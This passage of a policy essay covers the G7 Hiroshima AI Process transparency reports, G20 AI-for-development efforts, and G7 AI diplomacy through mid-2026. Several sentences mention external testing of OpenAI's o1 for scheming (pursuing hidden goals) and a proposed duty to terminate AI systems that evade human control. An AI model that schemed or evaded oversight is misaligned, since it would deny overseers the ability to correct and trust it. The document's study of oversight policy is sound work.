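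On human oversight, OpenAI mentions "inadequate human-in-the-loop processes or unclear escalation paths". These are faults in a company's procedures and do not cover a model that evades control. In its next answer, OpenAI does say it evaluates models for "autonomy" but gives no results.

OpenAI gives more specific details about testing. Before releasing GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries. Two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, tested a later model, o1, for its ability to do AI research and for scheming (pursuing hidden goals). OpenAI had already reported these tests in the documents it published with the models.

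Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same first question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. The report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's.

### Who reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the reporting organisations, which included the four large American developers, seven big Japanese technology and telecommunications companies, several small consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school was eligible because the OECD defined "advanced AI systems" so broadly that the term covers most AI.

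The OECD list of submissions had 25 reports for 2025 and another 35 for 2026 by the end of November. Sixteen organisations reported in both years.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |

France went from no reporting organisations to ten in the year of its presidency, which suggests that a host can recruit companies at home. Japan had a similar advantage in the first round as the sponsor of the process. Italy commissioned the framework, but no Italian organisation has reported, not even the two on the task force, iGenius and Leonardo.

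Meta, xAI and Mistral are the most prominent Western developers that have not reported, although Meta and Mistral helped design the questionnaire. No Chinese developer has reported, although some of the best open-weight models come from China. Under the original rules, an organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had adhered to the OECD Recommendation, and China met none of these conditions.

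### What the first reports contained

In September 2025, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 reports. It found that larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Organisations with highly capable models, such as OpenAI, had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A few were looking at security problems that more general AI could cause.

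Other practices were less developed, according to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Many organisations worked with governments and universities, but fewer worked with civil society groups.

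The OECD took these practices from the companies' own descriptions, so it could count how many firms reported a safeguard but could not assess how well the safeguard worked.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) was a more critical study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. It drew on 24 reports, interviews with people involved in the process and 110 survey responses. It found that most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

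The companies' reports also differed in scope. Thirteen covered the whole organisation, ten combined that with details of specific models, and one was mainly about models. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems, which makes its report hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by publication. These ties could have softened the study's criticism, but they give little reason to doubt the weaknesses it reports.

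### Version 2.0 and smaller firms

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a second version of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework in Paris. Tech7, a technology industry group, organised the launch event alongside the French G7 presidency's digital ministerial meeting. Organisations from seven countries had tested the new version. The OECD (2026) said it would broaden participation, "with a particular focus on small and medium enterprises".

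Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but changes how companies answer. Model developers, application developers and deployers now focus on the questions that fit their role. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each carries it out. The OECD also added questions about AI agents.

The OECD published 31 reports under the new version in October. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the organisations behind them build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. Assessing the whole system matters because the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than without it. One very small firm reported examining what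 each AI tool "could do without human action".

These figures are the best argument for the new format, since the free-text answers of 2025 would have been much harder to count. They also show that six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks.

The shift towards smaller firms has done less to expand coverage of frontier AI. Of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026, Canada's Cohere is the only major developer of general-purpose models. The others include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. Such firms can cause harm with AI, but the G7 members wrote the code for "the most advanced AI systems", and a transport operator has little influence over how those systems are built.

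More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 had done so by the end of November. Mistral had pledged but not reported, and Amazon and SoftBank had reported in 2025 but not yet again. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, gives a deadline of 15 January 2027.

### Japan's Friends Group

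Japan kept working on the process after handing over the G7 chair. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which lets governments support the aims of the process without joining the G7 or passing any law. The group had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026. In February 2025 Japan added a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations. It grew from 16 founding members to 38 in just over a year and included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme.

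The groups met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) records 190 participants, including delegations from 34 Friends Group members and 32 partner organisations. Japan was the only G7 country represented by someone of ministerial rank. The other eight countries represented at that level were Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland.

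At the end of the meeting, Japan announced an action plan for 2026, a set of voluntary steps for members on AI governance and the use of AI in society. The World Bank announced an AI academy to train people, particularly in developing countries. Takemi reports that Japan also ran a week-long programme for AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. This is more practical help than the G7 texts offer and may explain part of the group's appeal to governments with few AI specialists.

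In January 2026, the OECD's eligibility rules for the reporting framework still excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Cambodia. Two months later, ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches in Tokyo. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every member of the group.

Callegari and Alaamer of the World Economic Forum see the Friends Group as a way for countries without AI laws to align with shared principles first. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, they cite Southeast Asia, where the Hiroshima process supports a regional roadmap for responsible AI. But joining the group requires so little that its size is weak evidence of influence. The group mainly gives Japan an audience that does not depend on who chairs the G7.

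### What the G7 said under Canada and France

Under Canada's presidency, the G7 began using the process to encourage AI adoption. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders launched a roadmap to help businesses adopt AI and planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust". Japan's package had presented the code as a way to manage the risks of advanced systems. In the roadmap, the leaders used it to reassure businesses and customers who might otherwise hesitate to use AI.

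The ministers went into more detail in Montréal that December. They recognised that the reporting framework could build users' trust, noted the "interest in its continued uptake" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 partly meet that request. The ministers did not set a target for participation or ask the missing developers to join.

In 2026, France supported the process mainly at ministerial level. The new version came out alongside its digital ministerial meeting, and the French presidency issued its own press release. The advocacy group CAIDP counts France among the presidencies that reaffirmed the process. But at Évian, the leaders did not use the reporting framework for their new work on frontier AI, even though most of the developers involved already reported under it.

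### Do the reports reveal anything new?

The reports add little to what was already public about the leading developers. OpenAI summarised published policies and test results, and Anthropic mostly linked to them. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, especially large firms with many public documents. Smaller organisations tended to answer directly in the form.

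New information is therefore most likely to come from the organisations with the least influence over frontier risk. It may still help a business choose a supplier, but it does little to help a government judge whether a new model is dangerous.

Links also weaken the reports as a record. Companies can change a web page at any time, so a reader who follows Anthropic's 2025 links a year later may not find what the company meant to cite. Annual reports would be most useful for showing when a company had dropped a safeguard, but only if the answers themselves contain the details.

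The reports do put companies' answers to the same questions in one place. Researchers can now ask why a company left a field blank, which was harder when each company chose its own topics.

### Does anyone check them?

At Trento, the ministers wanted to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD has interpreted this narrowly, publishing and analysing the reports without checking them. It says on its website that it does "not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by MIT FutureTech, describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

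Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed, when, and what the auditor found. This would require little of the OECD, which would not have to do any auditing, and would help readers distinguish tested claims from untested ones.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address each one. This would be an important change from the 2025 form, because outsiders can check a list of risks and matching safeguards for gaps, which they cannot do with only a description of how a company classifies risks.

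According to the OECD, participants objected strongly to any ranking of reports, because it could penalize companies for being honest and discourage them from taking part. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since as long as nobody checks the answers, a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But this is also an argument for verification, which would make hiding a weakness riskier.

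Companies with weak practices also have an interest in avoiding comparison. Bogen and colleagues note that if outsiders cannot tell strong practices from weak ones, reporting does little for a careful company's reputation.

Supporters answer that the framework was never meant to replace law. Salesforce, a business software company that has reported in both years, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that common reporting reduces the fragmentation of AI governance. CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the reports but told the G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments were not enough. It called for enforceable rules, including a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control. Such a duty would go further than the controllability principle Japan proposed in 2016.

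### Has any company changed its conduct?

The best evidence of change concerns companies' internal organisation. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. Bogen and colleagues also heard that the exercise helped companies find gaps and bring existing policies together. In their survey, they asked participants whether it had encouraged policy changes, but they do not name a policy that any company changed.

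These benefits are plausible, especially for firms that had never described their AI governance in one document. But they are modest, and the organisations reporting them chose to take part and have reason to justify the effort.

Companies' safety practices may owe more to other pressures than to the G7 code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that the first reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. The large American developers had also accepted most of the code's content before it existed, in the White House commitments of 2023. A company's report of outside testing therefore does not show that the G7 prompted the testing.

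Events in 2026 are a harder test, because some leading developers weakened their promises while taking part. In its 2025 report to the OECD, Anthropic said it trained all its staff on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of that policy. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it also ranked Anthropic first among the companies it assessed, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain the criticism.

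Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's wider finding that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. All three have taken part in the framework, DeepMind through Google. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have not taken part, and they received failing grades.

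This pattern probably arises because companies with stronger practices are more willing to describe them, rather than because reporting improves conduct. Meta does not fit the pattern neatly, since it came fourth without submitting a report, and the order of events does not suggest that the framework made any of the leading three safer. The framework's questions cover when companies update their risk policies, but a company can weaken a policy, report the new version and remain a participant in good standing.

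Mandatory reporting has a better record in climate policy. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain required them to publish those emissions. The comparison is imperfect because emissions are easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. The climate example also supports part of the OECD's approach, since common voluntary reporting gave regulators a format they could later make compulsory. The G7 cannot make reporting mandatory itself, but any member could write the OECD's questions into its own law and require evidence for the answers.

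## India, Brazil and South Africa, 2023 to 2025: AI for development in the G20

While the G7 was writing a code for the companies that build advanced AI, three developing countries in a row chaired the G20. India, Brazil and South Africa argued that the main problem for most of the world was too little access to AI. G20 leaders accepted this in general terms at all three summits but committed no money. Ministers dropped most of this position in 2026, when the United States held the chair.

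The three hosts coordinated unusually well for a group with no secretariat. In 2024 they formed the G20 troika of previous, current and next presidencies. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, President Cyril Ramaphosa said South Africa had built on "the developmental agenda" of Indonesia, India and Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025).

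### India: shared digital systems

India's main digital topic in 2023 was digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that governments and companies can build services on. Digital identity lets a government pay benefits directly to people and lets a bank open accounts where it has no branch. India had built such systems at home and wanted to share the model.

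The G20's Digital Economy Working Group handled the subject, and digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August. At the New Delhi summit in September, G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for building these systems and India's plan for an online repository through which countries could share them. They gave weaker backing to the proposal most likely to cost other members money, only taking note of the One Future Alliance, through which India wanted to give poorer countries technical help and "adequate funding support".

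AI came last in the leaders' section on technology, after crypto-assets, central bank digital currencies and digital tools for farmers. The leaders wanted to use AI "for Good and for All", in particular to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030 on poverty, health, education and other subjects. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to rules that "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks", which would have governments do more to increase the benefits than to address the risks.

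At the New Delhi summit in 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and listed subjects that "must be addressed", including safety and "appropriate human oversight", without saying who should address them. They did not mention generative AI or the draft principles for developers of advanced AI that G7 ministers had published two days before the summit opened.

India's presidency also made the African Union a permanent member of the G20. This mattered for AI two years later, when the African Union designed an initiative with South Africa, that year's host.

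### Brazil: inequality, work and reliable information

Brazil organised its 2024 presidency around hunger and poverty, sustainable development, and the reform of global institutions. The G20's digital ministers met in Maceió on 13 September. In the G20 (2024) declaration, they warned that AI could widen the gaps within and between countries. They called for training, joint research and voluntary technology transfer, and stressed that developing countries need their own data, computing power and expertise. Brazil presented a toolkit, made with the UN's education and science agency UNESCO, to help governments assess how ready they are for AI.

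Brazil's most distinctive subject was "information integrity", by which the ministers meant people's access to reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information. They argued that AI had greatly increased the speed and reach of false information and hate speech. They therefore said that any AI that selects, moderates or generates content should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight". Outsiders can check how an auditable system ranks or removes posts instead of relying on the platform's description.

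At Rio de Janeiro in November, G20 leaders repeated the concern about disinformation but left out the word "auditable". They called for transparency from platforms, in line with existing laws and policies.

The leaders went further than at New Delhi on jobs. They welcomed labour ministers' decision to draw up guidelines for using AI at work, and encouraged companies to consult their workers when introducing new technology. They also kept India's "pro-innovation" approach to rules, but now described it as one that would "limit risks while enabling us to benefit".

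Under Brazil's presidency, the G20 leaders placed AI in the part of their declaration on reforming global institutions, and the presidency's website, G20 Brasil, did the same in its summary. This made AI partly a question of who takes part in decisions. The leaders recognised the need to include "the voices of developed and developing countries" and the role of the United Nations. They also mentioned generative AI, but the G20 AI Principles they reaffirmed still lacked the OECD's new clause on overriding AI systems.

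India, Brazil and South Africa issued their own declaration on digital infrastructure, AI and data at the same summit. Despite its misleading headline, the Daily Guardian's *G20 endorses declaration on DPI, AI, data for governance* (2024) reports that only "several" G20 countries endorsed the declaration, along with some guests and international organisations. The declaration, the fullest joint statement of the three hosts' programme, therefore never became a G20 text.

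### South Africa: a task force and AI for Africa

G20 leaders at the Rio summit had looked forward to a high-level task force on AI and innovation under South Africa's presidency. South Africa created the task force and added data governance to its title. The Digital Economy Working Group also kept AI among its four priorities, so two G20 bodies worked on AI in 2025.

Both groups finished their work in Cape Town on 29 and 30 September. Mondli Gungubele, then South Africa's deputy communications minister, had hoped in his speech *3rd meeting G20 Task Force AI data governance* for a ministerial declaration in which "the voice of the global South is embedded in every line". Instead, South Africa issued two statements in the chair's name. The list of annexes in the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) still contains a drafting comment from the European Union, which suggests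 that members had negotiated the wording in detail. Neither statement names the members that would not sign.

The task force covered AI in public services, scientific research, deepfakes and data in local languages. Its most original work was on data. In an annex to the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), South Africa reported that the discussions had encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, "including where they extract data value". The annex also covers consent and payment for people who hold rights in the data. South Africa raised a question that the Osaka leaders had left out, but only in a non-binding annex.

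The African Union and South Africa also created the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. It concentrates on four things that African countries need in order to develop AI:

- access to computing power;
- skilled people and training;
- good datasets that represent African populations;
- infrastructure.

According to Gungubele, a conference would showcase AI projects from all 54 African countries to attract partners and investors. UNESCO contributed a Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which helps governments write AI policies.

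### A summit without the United States

Johannesburg hosted the first G20 summit in Africa on 22 and 23 November 2025, and the United States stayed away. President Trump had accused the South African government of mistreating white Afrikaners. The Lowy Institute reports that he also objected to how South Africa handed over the presidency afterwards and did not invite it to the 2026 meetings.

The summit adopted its declaration on the first day, according to Daily News' *G20 Summit in South Africa* (2025). On AI, G20 leaders welcomed the task force's work and the launch of AI for Africa. They noted UNESCO's facility, reaffirmed the 2019 principles and again recognised the role of the United Nations.

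The American absence did not produce a bolder text on AI. In the task force's statement, the G20 "will promote" access to computing power in African countries, but the leaders wrote only that they "encourage the promotion of access". They asked for voluntary contributions of money and technology but did not name an amount, a deadline or an organisation to manage them. Other members with computing power to offer may have been cautious too. The leaders also left out the references from New Delhi and Rio to a "pro-innovation" approach and to further discussions on "international governance for AI".

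The boycott did more damage after the summit. The United States was about to take over the G20 presidency, and many of the companies that own the computing power African governments wanted are based there. It had little reason to feel bound by a declaration it had taken no part in.

### Why access came first

The hosts based their argument on what a country needs to use AI well. The Cape Town ministers said about 2.6 billion people lacked internet access, for reasons including a lack of electricity and the price of devices. A country with few data centres and AI engineers, and little digital data in its own languages, has to rent systems that foreign companies designed for other users. This sends money abroad, and the country may not be able to adapt the systems.

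The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in Cape Town that a few actors control the world's data and computing power. It said African countries could end up "dependent on external platforms, tools, and models", with no digital industry of their own. On this view, waiting for AI to become safer also does harm, because these countries fall further behind in the meantime.

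The Cape Town ministers cited a World Bank estimate that more than 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the next decade, while the economy will create only about 420 million jobs. They hoped that AI and other digital technology would help small firms create some of the missing jobs.

Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, argued for African sovereignty over AI in her *Keynote Statement* at Cape Town. She said that Africans were "no longer willing to just be consumers" of AI designed elsewhere. She wanted African countries to invest in computing power, protect their data as a strategic asset and own the resulting intellectual property. She added that sovereignty meant entering partnerships "from a position of strength", not isolation.

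There is also a safety case for building capacity, because governments need it to govern AI as well as to use it. A government without technical staff can't test an AI system that its hospitals want to buy, or tell whether a company is complying with the law. The South Centre recommended strengthening regulatory readiness, and UNESCO's facility and Brazil's toolkit have a similar purpose.

### Harm that crosses borders

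A dangerous AI model can harm countries that have no AI industry. Criminals could use one to attack a hospital's computers from abroad, and a disease designed with its help would spread across borders. Poorer countries might suffer more than the countries where companies built the model, because they often have fewer security specialists and weaker health systems. They therefore have a strong interest in how the leading developers test and control their systems, whether or not they have access to those systems.

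The G20 leaders did not refer to AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control in their sections on AI in 2023, 2024 or 2025, though they included "safety" and "human oversight" in lists. Brazil and South Africa could have borrowed wording on several of these dangers from the Hiroshima code.

In public, the three hosts addressed a different concern. Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, said AI without strong oversight could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust", iAfrica reported. The Cape Town ministers named deepfakes, fraud, identity theft and sexual images made without consent, which they said tended to affect children, women and older people most. They also supported expert evaluation and auditing of AI's "real-world performance", which is different from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Gungubele thought governments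 would earn trust in AI through inclusive development.

Many people in poorer countries already face these harms. But the answer does not address the objection, because a country can reduce bias and fraud and still be exposed to a severe accident or attack that starts elsewhere.

A better reply from the hosts would have been that governments and companies in rich countries had written most of the rules for advanced AI without India, Brazil or South Africa, so it was reasonable for the three to ask for a place in the discussion before endorsing its results. The need for consensus was another obstacle, because China, Russia and the United States would all have had to accept any text on frontier risk. No public record shows whether a host tried to propose one.

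The development argument is more convincing as advice to a government with few engineers and a small budget than as an agenda for the G20, whose members include the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The G20 could have included a paragraph on testing those models without reducing Africa's access to computing power.

Access to AI can conflict with safety. The Cape Town ministers encouraged the use of open-source models, which a country can run and adapt without a foreign company's permission. Criminals can use those models too, and the ministers addressed this risk only by saying that the models should be "safe, secure and trustworthy".

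### Repositories, funds and phrases

The initiatives with the most money behind them were not the G20's own.

| Initiative | Date | Money announced | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's repository of digital public infrastructure | 2023 | None in the G20 texts | Ministers' meeting recalled it in September 2025 |
| One Future Alliance (India) | 2023 | None | The idea reappeared in 2025 without the name |
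| Initiative on climate information (Brazil) | 2024 | None in the G20 texts | Brazil planned to develop it with the UN and UNESCO |
| AI for Africa (African Union and South Africa) | 2025 | None in the G20 texts | Missing from the G20 innovation statement of 2026 |
| Digital Inclusion Fund (B20, the G20's business group) | 2025 | 100 million dollars | Not open for applications when announced |
| United Arab Emirates' pledge for AI in Africa | 2025 | 1 billion dollars | Separate national commitment |
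| AI 10 Billion Initiative (African Development Bank and UN Development Programme) | 2026 | Up to 10 billion dollars by 2035 | Moving from launch to delivery in October 2026 |

The announcement of the B20 fund could easily be mistaken for a result. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* reports that the organisers still had to find their main investors. According to iAfrica, they also had not decided how to run the fund. The fund is for digital businesses in general, including connectivity and financial services.

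The United Arab Emirates attended the Johannesburg summit as a guest. Startup Scene's *$1B African AI Infrastructure Expansion Unveiled by UAE at G20 Summit* describes the country's pledge as covering infrastructure and AI services for the public sector. South Africa's presidency gave the Emirates a prominent place to announce the pledge, but the commitment did not come from a G20 text.

The AI 10 Billion Initiative has the largest target, at $10 billion. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched it in Nairobi in February 2026 (Channel Africa, *AfDB, UNDP launch $10 bln AI initiative to drive inclusive digital growth*). Its sponsors hope to raise the money over nine years, including from private investors. Officials from the two organisations met in Abidjan in October to move the initiative towards delivery (UNDP, 2026). Both organisations had advised South Africa's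 G20 presidency, and the initiative's aims overlap with those of AI for Africa. The G20 may have helped develop the idea, but the initiative belongs to two organisations that have their own staff and do not need the next host's approval.

AI for Africa had no such protection. In September 2025 the South Centre still described an AI for Africa Fund as under exploration. At the same summit, South Africa offered dedicated resources to support a separate G20 framework for African economic growth until 2030, and the World Bank set up a multi-donor fund for another African programme. G20 members could therefore have given the AI initiative money and a manager, as they did for other subjects.

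The hosts' phrases were reused more widely than their programmes. "For good and for all" appeared in the leaders' texts of 2023, 2024 and 2025. India's framework for digital infrastructure was also mentioned at Maceió, and Brazil's term "information integrity" at Cape Town.

### After the change of chair

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025. One of its four working groups covered technological innovation, so AI stayed on the agenda, but the development task force did not continue. In their statement from Chapel Hill, the G20 ministers "acknowledge" earlier work, including the 2019 principles, in one sentence.

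| Subject | Johannesburg leaders, 2025 | Chapel Hill ministers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | Reaffirmed | Acknowledged |
| Main purpose of AI | Reducing inequality, sustainable development | Productivity, prosperity, better public services |
| Role of the United Nations | Recognised | Not mentioned |
| AI for Africa | Welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Help for developing countries | Computing power, data, skills and infrastructure | Capacity to run intellectual property systems |
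| Approach to rules | A list of subjects to address, including regulation and safety | "Pro-innovation", with existing sector rules where appropriate |

The ministers also dropped inequality between countries, disinformation and digital public infrastructure. They kept "data free flow with trust", a general reference to capacity development and a mention of countries' "different levels of development". They titled the opening part of the statement with India's term "pro-innovation", which the leaders in Johannesburg had left out. India's phrase fitted American policy better than South Africa's did, though the American government did not need India to give it the idea.

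Brazil, India, China and the African Union accepted the 2026 statement without a paragraph on development, perhaps because insisting on one could have left them with no statement at all. They could have refused.

The three former hosts could also pursue AI governance outside the G20. The South Centre observed that the task force's work echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies to which all three belong. In 2024, the G20 digital ministers, meeting under Brazil's presidency, had offered their discussions as input to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

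IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025) lists Britain as the G20 host for 2027 and South Korea for 2028. If neither takes up AI for development, the earliest a developing country could use the presidency to return it to the agenda is 2029.

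## Italy, Canada and France, 2024 to 2026: work, adoption and access to frontier models

After Japan's presidency, the focus of the G7's AI work changed almost every year. Italy concentrated on workers and Africa in 2024, and Canada on the use of AI in business and government in 2025. France planned to make children's safety online a main theme of its summit at Évian in June 2026. But three days before it opened, the United States cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models, and much of the discussion turned to access to frontier AI.

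### Italy: work and Africa

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, invited Pope Francis to the AI session at the Apulia summit on 14 June 2024. He was the first pope to attend a G7 summit. Francis argued that people must keep control over decisions about human lives, and gave the example of software that helps judges decide whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. He also asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

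In the Apulia communiqué, the G7 leaders recognised that countries need a framework for the responsible military use of AI. They did not agree to ban AI weapons, which leaves governments free to develop them.

Italy had more success with employment. The leaders announced an action plan on AI at work, meant to protect workers' rights and give people access to retraining, and asked their labour ministers to write it. The ministers adopted the plan in Cagliari that September.

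The leaders also backed the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy set up in Rome with the UN Development Programme to support AI businesses in Africa. Meloni's government was already pursuing the Mattei Plan, its own programme of investment and energy deals with African countries, and would probably have wanted something like the hub even without the G7.

Most of what the leaders wrote about safety concerned monitoring the Hiroshima code, which Italy had inherited from Japan. They also wanted the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, to work more closely with its counterparts in other countries. A year later the Trump administration gave the institute a new name without the word "safety".

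Italy's hub has continued after its presidency ended. In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers described it as deepening partnerships with Africa, expanding computing infrastructure and supporting start-ups, but gave no figures. They did not mention the action plan on work by name. The G7's working group on social policy and employment has continued to address the subject and has created an online AI Training Hub for companies and their staff.

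### Canada: AI for prosperity

The G7 met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. Four months earlier, the United States had refused to sign the declaration of France's AI Action Summit in Paris. Canada gave up on a single communiqué and sought agreement on separate statements, one of them called "AI for Prosperity".

The statement covers the use of AI by governments and small firms, AI's energy needs, and access for developing countries. The roadmap for businesses was Canada's best-known contribution, but according to the G7 Research Group, the leaders also told their ministers to "explore strategic investments" that would speed up the use of AI in the public sector, and to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year.

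The leaders wanted AI to be "secure, responsible and trustworthy", but they did not say what would make it so or discuss dangerous capabilities or testing before release. On energy, according to the text from the Prime Minister of Canada, they hoped to find solutions that "mitigate negative externalities", meaning solutions that limit the harm power-hungry data centres do to other people.

Kirton reports that G7 members complied at an average rate of 91% with the AI, quantum and digital commitments they made at Kananaskis, and the United States at 84%. His average for all the G7's AI commitments is 74%. The 91% rate partly reflects how little the Kananaskis commitments required, since a government that already wanted its companies to use AI had nothing to change.

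France also took up Canada's work easily. The ministers delivered the energy work plan, and France used it in 2026 to commission a survey of voluntary schemes for measuring how much energy AI models consume. France and the OECD also built a tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI, drawing on a blueprint for adoption from the Canadian year. Both projects suited France, which had its own reasons to promote AI in small firms. Energy was the hardest part. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the ministers "only nodded to" the subject after months of negotiations. The published declaration still contains two stray closing brackets in the passage on energy. Diplomats put brackets around wording they have not yet agreed, so the argument may have lasted until very late.

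### The American order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-Americans, both in the United States and abroad, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The company probably had no quick way to check the nationality of everyone who used the models through an employer's account.

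The administration cited national security but did not specify the concern. The National reported that President Trump also attacked Anthropic on social media as a "radical left" and "woke" company. Kirton calls the measure an executive order, but Quartz (2026) describes it as export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Quartz's description fits better with Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department, which continued during the summit.

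Mythos was the model that mattered most to the other governments. Anthropic had developed it to find flaws in computer code so that owners could repair them, but attackers can use the same ability to break in. Before the order, the company had let selected organisations in "more than 15 countries", including hospitals and suppliers of power and water, scan their own systems with it, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). The European Union was also seeking access so that it could study the model. The order therefore took a defensive tool away from American allies while they were still worried about its misuse.

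The other leaders saw that their countries depended on decisions in Washington. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said in Dublin on his way to Évian that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big American companies.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, but the United States changed the agenda more than France could. Over the weekend before the Évian summit, it created an issue that any chair would have had to include.

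### Company heads at the table

France had already arranged for AI executives to meet the leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026), published early on 12 June, cites a guest list from the French presidential office and the companies' confirmation that they would attend. The order gave the meeting a new purpose but did not prompt it.

The working lunch on 17 June was the last big session of the summit. France invited 12 company heads, and the names in news reports add up to that number:

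- from the United States, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce;
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company;
- one each from Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (Britain) and Sarvam AI (India).

Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. He brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also took part in the summit.

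Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the guest list as evidence that the other members wanted AI industries of their own. This is plausible, since a list based only on technical importance would not have included one company from each of them. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that he wanted to extend his company's partnerships to every G7 country, so that customers would own their models and data and run the models on local computers.

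The only earlier session of this kind was at Deauville in 2011. The host, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted more rules for the internet, and executives including Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook urged governments not to regulate too early. In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies brought proposals for international standards.

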